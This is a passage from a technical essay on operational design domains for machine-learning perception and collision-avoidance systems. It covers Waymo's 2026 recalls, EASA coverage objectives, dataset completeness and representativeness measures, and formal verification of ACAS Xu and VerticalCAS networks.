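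### Sampling what nobody can specify

Engineers would probably claim only that a detector errs rarely enough, not that it is right about every frame its ODD allows, and this weaker claim can still hold despite the argument. Abrecht and colleagues agree that nobody can specify an ODD down to the pixels, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. They propose using the ODD to plan where and when to collect data, and relying on chance to capture the unspecified details. That is a reason to record in varied real conditions instead of on a test track or in a simulator, where a mural appears only if someone thinks to include it.

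If the data contain murals as often as the streets do, the measured error rate already includes the errors that murals cause, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. This is a good answer to the argument as long as the mix of unlisted details stays the same. Suppose a detector errs on 20% of frames with a large mural and 0.1% of all others. In a city where 1% of the frames show a mural, its overall error rate is

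0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

In a second city, 10% of the frames show one:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

The error rate is seven times as high, although the model and the ODD are unchanged and both cities satisfy the ODD equally well. The operator would have no reason to expect the increase unless someone had considered murals.

Rare details are a problem even when the detector stays in the same city. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a model may make less accurate predictions for objects that hardly appear in the data than for common ones, and that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. In the first city, a detail that appears in one frame in a million would barely alter the measured error rate, even if the detector got every such frame wrong.

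### Inputs outside the ODD that the model handles well

A model can also work outside the conditions described for it. The model in the x² example stays within its tolerance for some distance beyond 1, the end of its intended range. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may be right about an input unlike any in its training data, but that a steady supply of such inputs makes errors more likely. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog or rain, are equally difficult for a model.

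An ODD based on human difficulty can therefore be too narrow and too wide at once. It might exclude a light mist in which the detector works perfectly and include the sunny street with the mural. Excluding the mist reduces availability, because the vehicle stops or hands over control when it could have continued, and including the street can reduce safety.

Showing that either mistake has been made also takes a different amount of evidence. One wrong output is enough to show that a permitted condition contains a bad input, but a right output in mist shows very little about the next misty frame, so it doesn't justify adding mist to the ODD. Mist stays outside the domain of validity, as the term is used here, until someone has good reason to rely on the model there, even if the model would be right every time.

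### Ryan and McDermid's proposal

Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, conclude that relying too much on a human-centred operating domain will give engineers false confidence and lead them to miss safety problems. They think more formal ODDs, more edge-case tests or more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", at a cost that may be out of proportion to the benefit.

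A team might gain false confidence by listing 200 combinations of weather, road and lighting, collecting 5,000 images for each, and getting good results throughout. Each cell in the results table shows only how the model did on 5,000 of the images that fit the description, even though 200 green cells look like a completed test of the domain. If none of the collected images contains a mural, the table looks the same whether or not murals are harmless. Ryan and McDermid's short position paper, however, supports its argument with the street-art picture and one fatal accident, not with a measurement of how confident engineering teams are or how often they are wrong.

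They propose focusing on examining the trained model. Engineers would still begin with a human-written domain and use it to design the model. They would then examine the model to find its "actual" operating domain, which corresponds most closely to the region of acceptable error R. Comparing the two domains would reveal gaps, and the engineers would refine the description and use it for safety analysis. For each gap, they would look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if the risk was severe enough and no other measure dealt with it better.

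For instance, if interrogation showed that a detector mistook murals for buses, the engineers might leave the network unchanged and have the vehicle check each detected bus against a radar measurement. They would also have to decide how long a lapse the system can tolerate. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than half a metre in one frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera, but about 42 metres in a three-second lapse.

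Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that retraining may change the model's actual domain substantially, which would require updating the safety analysis and even the system's design. They also note that someone has to translate the model's internal representation of the world into terms safety engineers can use. They are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

The translation may be the hardest part, because it can bring back the original problem. If the refined description is in words, such as "city streets without large murals", many arrays still fit it, and some of those may cause errors because of a detail it doesn't list. A description based on the network's internal values may separate good inputs from bad ones more accurately, but a safety engineer cannot tell from a list of 512 numbers whether a vehicle will meet such inputs on a school run. Interrogation therefore seems better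 suited to producing a growing list of known weaknesses than a complete domain. That list would still be useful, and it would include weaknesses that nobody could anticipate when writing an ODD before training.

Interrogation already works for models with few inputs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues found every error their VerticalCAS networks made on the grid and stored corrections outside the networks instead of retraining them, which closely fits the York proposal. The preconditions that Ahmed and colleagues computed are a step in the same direction for small models with no existing list of right answers. For a model that takes camera images, an interrogator has to choose which of the possible images to try and needs to know the right answer for each.

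### Refining the description instead

The alternative is to improve the ODD. A developer who finds a bad input in I(d) can remove d from the ODD, but this also removes every good input that fits d. The developer can instead add a parameter that splits I(d) in two, and exclude only the set that contains the bad input. For example, adding a parameter for whether a large mural is in view would keep most city streets in the ODD.

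EASA already expects developers to refine an ODD repeatedly. Like Ryan and McDermid, it would start from a written domain and revise it after studying the model, so their disagreement is partly about where to focus effort. Refinement can close particular gaps. Mayilvahanan and colleagues closed one by adding drawings to a model's training data, which suggests that Ryan and McDermid underrate what the right data can do, although someone first had to identify that drawings were missing.

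Each refinement also makes the ODD harder to test. Twenty yes-or-no parameters give 1,048,576 combinations, so a million labelled images would average slightly less than one per combination. Logical rules like Rabe's can remove some combinations, but many different images can still fit each one that remains.

Splitting the ODD by place is more promising for things that don't move. A shuttle on a three-kilometre route passes a fixed set of buildings, and its developers can photograph every mural on the way in every season, but they can't photograph the people who will cross the road next year or what those people will be carrying. A small ODD therefore leaves fewer details unlisted, but still leaves some.

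Parameters that describe the image itself have a different advantage, which is that software can calculate them from the frame. For example, a few lines of code could check the brightness limit in the weld inspection ODD. But these parameters capture little of what an image shows. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a street photograph makes it look like static, yet its average brightness stays the same, and so does its contrast if measured by the standard deviation of the brightness values. A measure of blur or texture would probably flag the shuffled image, but it would not flag a sharp, well-lit photograph of a mural, because the image quality is good.

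Refinement also has no natural end. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world, and the novelties that Kaakai and colleagues describe are cases where a relevant parameter is missing. Showing that no further parameter is needed is much harder than showing that an added parameter fixed a known problem.

### The 2018 collision in Tempe

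The accident that Ryan and McDermid cite happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle controlled by a developmental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. In Ryan and McDermid's summary, the system failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. It repeatedly changed its classification of her, lost information about her path, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver.

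The changing labels fit the mismatch argument well. People easily recognize someone pushing a bicycle, and an ODD that mentions pedestrians and cyclists would seem to cover the scene. But a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one, and a person on foot next to a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

But the classifier's uncertainty does not fully explain the accident. An object moving into a vehicle's path is a reason to slow down whatever its label, so a system that tracked the pedestrian's movement could have responded even while the label kept changing. Designers decide how the software handles a change of label and when it warns the driver. Abrecht and colleagues use a chain of causes from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any equipment fault, which helps to separate the classifier's uncertainty from these design decisions. In this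 chain, a triggering condition in the scene activates a weakness in a component, the component produces an inadequate output, and this may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In Tempe, the pedestrian with the bicycle was the trigger and the unstable labels were the inadequate output. The vehicle's behaviour also depended on what the rest of the system did with those labels.

The accident is therefore weak evidence that written ODDs can't help. An engineer who had listed people pushing bicycles as a condition to test might well have found the problem. The accident better supports Ryan and McDermid's other recommendation, to look for safeguards in the system as well as in the model.

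### Waymo's recall over flooded roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet several times in 2026. US law requires a company to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. These reports provide more recent examples of how an automated vehicle can fail in conditions its operator had allowed.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an unoccupied vehicle came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The defect, as Waymo defines it, is that a vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water on a higher-speed road.

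On the day of the event, before changing the software, Waymo modified the vehicles' "approved scope of operation", in effect their ODD, to exclude more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the vehicles' maps. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

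This interim remedy is a good example of what a written domain can do. Waymo could apply it to the whole fleet within a day, without first finding out why the vehicle had kept going. But it works indirectly, by banning certain roads in bad weather. It therefore excludes many roads that would have stayed dry, and it would not prevent a vehicle from encountering water from a burst main in good weather.

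The report does not state the cause, and its field for describing the cause is blank. The vehicle detected the water, so it probably did not simply fail to recognise a flood. The software may have judged the water to be shallower than it was, the threshold for stopping may have been too high, or a learned planner may have been trained on too few examples of floods on fast roads. The last possibility would put a learned component outside its region of acceptable error, while a badly chosen threshold could occur in a system with no machine learning.

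### Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes

A second recall concerned construction zones on freeways and covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. Waymo's amended account of 2 July, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In six, on 11 and 19 April, vehicles in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

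Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of events. The second restriction, on 19 May, was to last until the company had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote staff give more help. The first version of Waymo's report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms.

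Waymo writes that this happened because the vehicles gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the perception software did not recognise a row of cones as a closed lane, the mismatch argument may apply, because a freeway in ordinary weather fits the description, which leaves out the arrangement of cones. If the software recognised the cones but treated some other hazard as more urgent, the fault lies in how the system weighed its options. The field for the cause is blank in both versions of the report, and the remedy does not reveal the cause either, because it addresses both recognition and priorities.

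The Phoenix events come closest to a failure of recognition, since Waymo states that the vehicles did not recognise the signs. But this statement is about the vehicles as a whole. A detector may have missed a sign in plain view, a truck may have hidden the sign, or the detector may have found it and a later step discarded it. Only the first case would be clear evidence that a learned component gave a wrong output for an input it should have handled.

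In November, Waymo again recalled vehicles over closed freeway lanes, 4,488 in total. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In the three later events, vehicles entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

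California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The department had approved a larger ODD for Waymo's service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy. As with the floods, the interim measure was to narrow the scope of operation.

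| Recall | Vehicles | What Waymo reported about the failure | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | vehicle may slow but not stop after detecting deep water | exclude more weather conditions and roads |
| Construction zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | restrict freeway driving |
| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | vehicle may enter a closed lane and keep driving | stop freeway driving |

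The return of the problem after June suggests that the first software update did not cover every way of closing a lane, but it doesn't show how well the update worked. There were 13 events within 38 days in the spring and 11 within 40 days in the autumn, but without the freeway distance driven in each period, we can't calculate whether the rate rose or fell. The November recall also included sixth-generation vehicles, which the June recall did not. Waymo maintains that its vehicles do better than comparable human drivers, which could be true on average even if they still handle one kind of scene badly.

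### Conditions that a vehicle has to recognise for itself

An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude closed lanes, but a vehicle in the next lane has to see the cones to stay out. The camera frames that show the cones come from an open lane, so they lie inside the ODD. The vehicle therefore relies on learned perception to stay within its ODD, although the ODD was supposed to set the limits of that same kind of perception.

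Maps and advance notices help with planned closures, which may be why Waymo included them in its June remedy. They help much less when the police close a road without warning. Rivers describes a Waymo vehicle that tried to overtake officers who were forming a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked the shoulder as well. Police cars, slow traffic and a shoulder are ordinary features of a freeway, so a list of them would not distinguish a roadblock from a traffic jam.

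Another of the November recalls shows that a single frame may not contain enough information to determine the right action. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. A frame without the officer could look just like one from an intersection where nobody is directing traffic, although the correct action may differ. No boundary around single images could separate the two cases. Each input must therefore include earlier frames that show the officer, but an ODD entry such as "intersections with manual traffic control" does not specify how many frames are needed.

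## Measuring whether data and tests cover the domain

Even an ODD that leaves out many details gives developers a list of conditions to check their data and tests against. They measure how many of these conditions the data and tests cover, and what share of the data and tests falls under each. For ordinary software, engineers often measure how much of the code their tests run. That measure is of little use for a neural network because the network usually performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run all of its code.

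### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it reaches every relevant part of the ODD, and representative if it follows the frequencies expected in operation. Suppose the ODD of a pedestrian detector has only two parameters, dry or rainy and day or night:

| | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operation | 70% | 20% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
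| Images in dataset A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Images in dataset B | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Dataset A is complete but far from representative. Dataset B has almost exactly the right proportions but contains no rainy nights. A developer could easily end up with a dataset like B by accident, because 1,000 images drawn at random from operation have a 37% chance of including no rainy nights.

Suppose the detector errs on 10% of images from rainy nights and 0.1% of all others. Its error rate in operation is then about 0.11%. The measured error rate would be about 2.6% on dataset A and about 0.1% on dataset B. Developers who know how often each condition occurs can correct the figure from A by weighting the results. B has no results for rainy nights, so developers can't use it to make this correction or to detect the high error rate in those conditions.

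### What EASA asks for

Two objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper deal with coverage. Under objective DM-08, a company seeking approval should confirm that its ODD and datasets are appropriate. EASA expects this to include checking that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under objective LM-16, the company should confirm that it has finished verifying the trained model. This includes evaluating the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and checking, across the whole ODD, that the output remains stable under small disturbances.

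Neither objective specifies the necessary level. EASA defines a dataset as complete if it covers the ODD to the extent set out in the data requirements, but the company writes those requirements itself. One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each, but the concept paper doesn't specify how large the boxes should be or how many points each should contain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting such objectives.

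EASA also suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions to look for clusters and empty areas, and expects the points to fill the plot evenly. This can reveal gaps, but representative data should be uneven if some conditions are much more common than others. A two-dimensional plot can also hide gaps, as Balestriero and colleagues' plots of cube corners showed.

### Earlier work by EASA and its partners

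In 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews. ForMuLA proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, however, the study tried this only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

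A two-year research project for EASA then tested a wider range of methods. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They tried existing methods on tables from a collision-avoidance system for drones, on images and on speech, although the speech tests gave no helpful results. None of the methods isolated even a few of the factors. The methods give what the team calls "fuzzy" information, which experts have to interpret. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to plan the data, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

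### Counting combinations for VerticalCAS

Stefani and colleagues wanted a number instead of an expert's impression. They divided the range of each VerticalCAS input into bins and counted how many combinations of bins contained at least one record from earlier simulations. They then collapsed two of the inputs into a single bin each:

| Input | Bins at first | Bins after collapsing |
|---|---|---|
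| Relative altitude, 1,500 ft up or down | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate, 3,200 ft per minute up or down | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate, same limits | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Next, they removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. One rule limits the relative altitude, because an intruder far above or below cannot become a threat in a few seconds. If τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, the largest relevant altitude difference in feet is

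h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

The 100 ft is the vertical separation that counts as a near collision, and 53.3 ft per second is the aircraft's maximum vertical rate of 3,200 ft per minute. Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 633 ft. About 26 seconds before, it reaches 1,500 ft, so the rule excludes nothing at earlier times.

The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft is moving away from the intruder's altitude, for example by descending while the intruder is above. These encounters make up half of the 192,000 combinations. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest, which leaves 76,416.

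The simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Before the two rules were applied, the rows had covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, so the rules discarded more than two thirds of the covered combinations. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The number of rows is a poor guide to coverage, since successive rows from one flight can fall into the same bin.

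The most useful result is the list of the 74,415 combinations without data. Developers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it and repeat the count. The kernel-based ODD described earlier is built from the records, so many of these gaps would fall outside it.

### What the collapsed inputs leave out

Collapsing the two inputs reduces the number of combinations by a factor of 288, whereas the two rules reduce it by a factor of only 2.5, so the collapsing needs a good justification. The previous advisory is an input that can change the system's output, although Stefani and colleagues argue that it serves to keep successive advisories consistent and doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. The version with safety nets has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a single test in a bin runs only one of the nine networks.

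The intruder's vertical rate has one bin because the intruder flew level in every simulation. The ODD in the same study allows it to climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft per minute, so the 2.62% applies to a much smaller domain than the ODD's. The same records could cover at most 9 × 6,455 = 58,095 of all 55,296,000 combinations, or about 0.1%.

Both exclusion rules also hold only if the intruder flies level. If both aircraft can climb or descend at the maximum rate, the vertical gap can close at 106.7 ft per second, and the altitude limit reaches 1,500 ft at 13 seconds instead of 26. An intruder 1,000 ft above with ten seconds to go could then collide with the aircraft, although the published limit excludes it. Stefani and colleagues point out that the formula must use the sum of both rates in such cases.

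The rule about aircraft moving apart also needs to change. Suppose an aircraft descends at 1,000 ft per minute with an intruder 500 ft above it. A level intruder gets further away, but one descending at 3,000 ft per minute closes the gap in 15 seconds.

Even with a level intruder, this rule could exclude states that matter, because it depends only on the current direction. The tests are supposed to reveal wrong advisories, such as one telling the descending pilot to climb, which could bring the aircraft to the intruder's altitude. The altitude limit allows for such a reversal because it assumes the maximum rate whatever the aircraft is doing.

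### Ten parameters with ten bins each

VerticalCAS has few inputs, but an ODD with ten parameters and ten bins for each has 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to test at one per second. Halving the bin width for the three inputs that Stefani and colleagues kept would multiply the number of combinations by eight. But a developer who puts the whole ODD into one bin gets 100% coverage from a single record. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the developers justified the bins before looking at the data.

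Pairwise coverage, the apparent meaning of LM-16, requires far fewer tests. The tests must include every combination of values for each pair of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

For ten parameters with ten bins each, 121 tests are enough to cover every pair of bins for any two parameters. The parameters are numbered from 0 to 9, and there is one test for each choice of a and b from 0 to 10. In that test, parameter k takes the remainder of a + k·b after division by 11. Because 11 is prime, any two parameters take every pair of values exactly once over the 121 tests. The remainders run from 0 to 10, but each parameter has only ten bins, numbered 0 to 9, so any value from 0 to 9 can replace each 10.

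A set of 121 pairwise tests leaves most combinations of three values untested, because it can contain at most 14,520 of the 120,000 combinations, or 12%. This matters for VerticalCAS, where the danger depends on altitude, vertical rates and time together. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 ft per minute reaches an intruder flying level 500 ft above it in ten seconds. Pairwise tests could include 500 ft with ten seconds, 500 ft with that climb rate, and that climb rate with ten seconds, all in different tests, without ever including the collision course.

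Stefani and colleagues' method requires coverage of every remaining combination, which is stricter than pairwise coverage. To reduce the number of combinations in larger ODDs, they suggest merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no difference that matters for safety. Developers could also use wider bins for less critical parameters. They could use a statistical model of which conditions occur together to leave out the least likely combinations, but the certification authority would have to agree, because strict completeness includes unlikely combinations. The VerticalCAS study did not try any of these measures, so their effect on a large ODD is still unknown.

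### How much one test in a bin establishes

In this method, one record is enough to cover a bin. Stefani and colleagues state that coverage shows only that someone tested the region, not that the model works there. They compare it to running a faulty line of ordinary code, which reveals the fault only if the fault corrupts the program's state and the error reaches the output.

A short calculation shows how little one successful test establishes. If the model fails on a share p of the inputs in a bin, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

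p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The approximation works well for large n. With one trial, the exact bound is 95%, so a model that gives a correct output on the only test in a covered bin could still fail on nine tenths of that bin.

To bring the bound down to one failure in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure in each bin, or about 229 million trials across all 76,416 bins. This gives 95% confidence for each bin individually. For 95% confidence in all the bins at once, the developer needs about 14,200 trials per bin, or 1.1 billion in total.

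The trials also have to be independent and drawn from the bin in the proportions that occur in operation. Successive rows from one simulated flight aren't independent, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand trials. Repeating the same input doesn't help either, because a fixed network normally gives the same output each time.

A developer could instead run 3,000 trials drawn at random from operation. If none failed, the overall failure rate would have an upper bound of one in a thousand. But there would be a 74% chance that no trial reached a bin that occurs once in 10,000 encounters. Representative tests are suited to estimating average risk, but finding a rare, dangerous condition requires tests spread across the ODD.

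Testing VerticalCAS itself doesn't require 229 million random trials, because the designers' table contains the correct answers and a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every point in a bin.

### Checking both properties together

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a loop that checks for both properties. Developers first check whether the data are representative and add data until they are. They then check that all the required combinations are present, and start again if any are missing. The study carries out only the first step, using simulation data for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart.

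ForMuLA used a chi-squared test to compare data with the distribution the ODD prescribes. The test adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. This total grows with the size of the dataset, so with enough data the test rejects data that differ only negligibly from that distribution. In the August study, it rejected the data for time to closest approach even though they match their target almost perfectly.

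Stefani and colleagues therefore chose two other measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

Here P is the share of operation that should fall into a bin, and Q is the share of the data that does. D is 0 when the two match. The study rates a value below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a fail, but these limits are its own, not EASA's. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the study assigns it a nominal share of one in a million.

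On this scale, dataset A from the weather example fails with a score of 0.58. Dataset B rates as excellent with 0.006, even though it has no rainy nights. The study therefore also requires every bin to contain data before the score counts.

The other measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-squared total divided by the number of records. The study rates values below 0.1 as excellent and 0.4 or more as a fail. These are its results for VerticalCAS, with 100 bins for each input:

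| Input | Bins with data | Divergence D | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |

The altitude data are much closer to complete than to representative. They fill almost 90% of the bins, but most of the data points lie within 500 ft of the aircraft, while the target distribution spreads over 2,800 ft in each direction.

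The reported values of V do not seem to follow from the formula. With at most 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 would mean a chi-squared total of at most 3.3. A test with 100 bins rejects only above about 123, so it would have accepted these data. The paper's discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom (99 here). If the software did so, the formula's values would be about ten times those reported. Time to closest approach would still be excellent at 0.013, but altitude would go from "good" to a clear fail at 1.7, which agrees with its divergence.

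The target distributions matter just as much, because records that fail against one target could pass against a better one. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data, so they chose the targets from expert knowledge. They acknowledge that the results for altitude and vertical rate are poor partly because the target is too broad, since real encounters cluster around small altitude differences.

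The study also checks one parameter at a time. If half of a dataset shows dry days and the other half rainy nights, rain and darkness each have a 50% share, and both could match their targets even though the dataset has no rainy days or dry nights. A completeness check would find these gaps, but once a few examples had filled them, neither check would detect that the proportions of the combinations were wrong.

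The August study states its limits more openly. Its ODD sets the intruder's vertical rate to 0 and leaves out the previous advisory, so a reader can see that the claim does not cover climbing intruders.

The two steps of the loop can also conflict. Stefani and colleagues put the representativeness step first because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. But adding data for missing combinations also changes the proportions. If a developer ran 3,000 trials in each of 76,416 bins and added them to the existing 1.97 million rows, the original rows would make up less than 1% of the total. A simple solution is to keep two test sets, one that matches the proportions seen in operation and one spread across the ODD.

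### What coverage can mean for images

Calculating a coverage percentage requires a complete list of the categories to be covered, and nobody can write that list for images. Developers can count combinations of described conditions, such as fog at dusk, but thousands of different images fit each combination. Stefani and colleagues' method also requires parameters with a natural order. Time of day can be expressed as a level of illumination, but types of clothing and the things people carry have no obvious order.

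Statistical tests work for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, but EASA warns in its concept paper that they may be too shallow for images, because no one can codify every possible background. As one alternative, EASA describes a function that estimates the probability that a whole dataset comes from the intended distribution. Developers can check such a function without labelling any images, but they still need examples of the intended distribution. If they recorded all of these examples in one summer, the function will not detect that a test set lacks snow.

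Another option is to define bins using the network's internal values. With 512 values and only two bins for each, there are about 10^154 combinations. Most of them probably correspond to no real photograph, and nobody knows which ones do. Stefani and colleagues also note that inputs with different meanings can produce similar internal values. If a detector represents a bus and a mural in nearly the same way, a photograph of a real bus also covers the mural's bin, so the coverage figure would be misleading for the very inputs the detector confuses.

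Developers can still estimate how often a vehicle will meet new kinds of object without listing those kinds. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good does this by counting the kinds that appear exactly once in a random sample. If annotators label 100,000 obstacles and 40 kinds appear only once, the probability that the next obstacle is of a new kind is about 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. A vehicle that meets 1,000 obstacles a day would then meet a new kind every two or three days on average. The estimate applies only while the vehicle drives in surroundings like those sampled, and it depends on how finely the annotators divide objects into kinds. If they label people on electric scooters as pedestrians, scooter riders will never count as a new kind.

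## What proofs and statistical guarantees assume about the domain

Coverage measures count the conditions that tests have reached. Proofs and statistical guarantees go further because they also apply to untested inputs. However, they establish only that the outputs have some property if the inputs meet certain assumptions. Showing that the inputs in operation meet those assumptions requires separate evidence.

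### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification of a neural network aims to prove that the output has a property P for every input in a given set X. Software searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. If it can show that none exists, P holds throughout X.

Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and standard methods can find any violation. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90, so a verifier must rule out most of them without trying each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this by putting off the choice between cases for as long as possible.

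They applied their method to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which advises an aircraft to turn left or right. An experimental version uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. Four of the ten properties they checked were:

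| Property | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the network never reports "clear of conflict" | 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of straight ahead, nearly opposite heading, both aircraft fast | holds in all 42 networks tested |
| With an intruder far away, the network reports "clear of conflict" | 36,000 to 60,760 ft away, a range of directions, nearly opposite heading, both aircraft fast | holds in the one network tested |
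| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | up to 60,760 ft away, a range of directions, similar heading | fails in the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | up to 60,760 ft away, every direction and heading | no answer before time ran out |

The proof in the top row covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but its X is small. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 ft per second or more, so the intruder crosses the 300 ft band in at most about 0.15 seconds. The check over every direction and heading would have covered far more of a flight, but it timed out.

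A proof also depends on someone choosing the right property. In the x² example, a verifier could easily confirm that the model's output lies between 0 and 1 for every input from 0 to 1, even though its error reaches 0.16. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, argues that specification is harder than verification. Katz and colleagues, for example, expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and slow, but this property failed in 35 of 36 networks. The failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

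### Level flight as a condition

Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories, so proving properties of single outputs does not establish that the aircraft will. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, addressed this for VerticalCAS. They started from collision-avoidance rules that Platzer and other researchers had already proved safe, derived which advisories the rules allow in each state, and checked whether the network ever gives any other. If it never does, the safety proof for the rules also applies to the network, with no time limit.

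Their domain X included level-flying intruders up to 8,000 ft above or below the aircraft, with 6 to 40 seconds to go. They checked the networks for eight previous advisories and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories from the analysis. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close to the intruder six seconds later.

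Teuber and colleagues then let the intruder climb or descend, and also found counterexamples for the two networks that had been proved safe for level flight. Whether these networks count as safe therefore depends on a single condition in X, that the intruder flies level. Stefani and colleagues' coverage figures for VerticalCAS also assume level flight, so combining them with this proof would not cover a climbing intruder.

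Anyone relying on the proof needs evidence that its condition holds. Ordinary code can check that altitude, vertical rate and time are within their limits, with a margin for sensor error. It can also check that the intruder is flying level now, but not that it will still be level in ten seconds. That assumption about the other pilot would need support from flight records or an agreement between the two aircraft.

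Christensen and colleagues checked their safety nets only at grid points, so their input domain X is the grid itself. Real measurements almost always fall between grid points, so the result needs an additional rule there, such as rounding to the nearest grid point. In an earlier version, other researchers verified 304,000 continuous boxes instead of grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no time left until loss of vertical separation.

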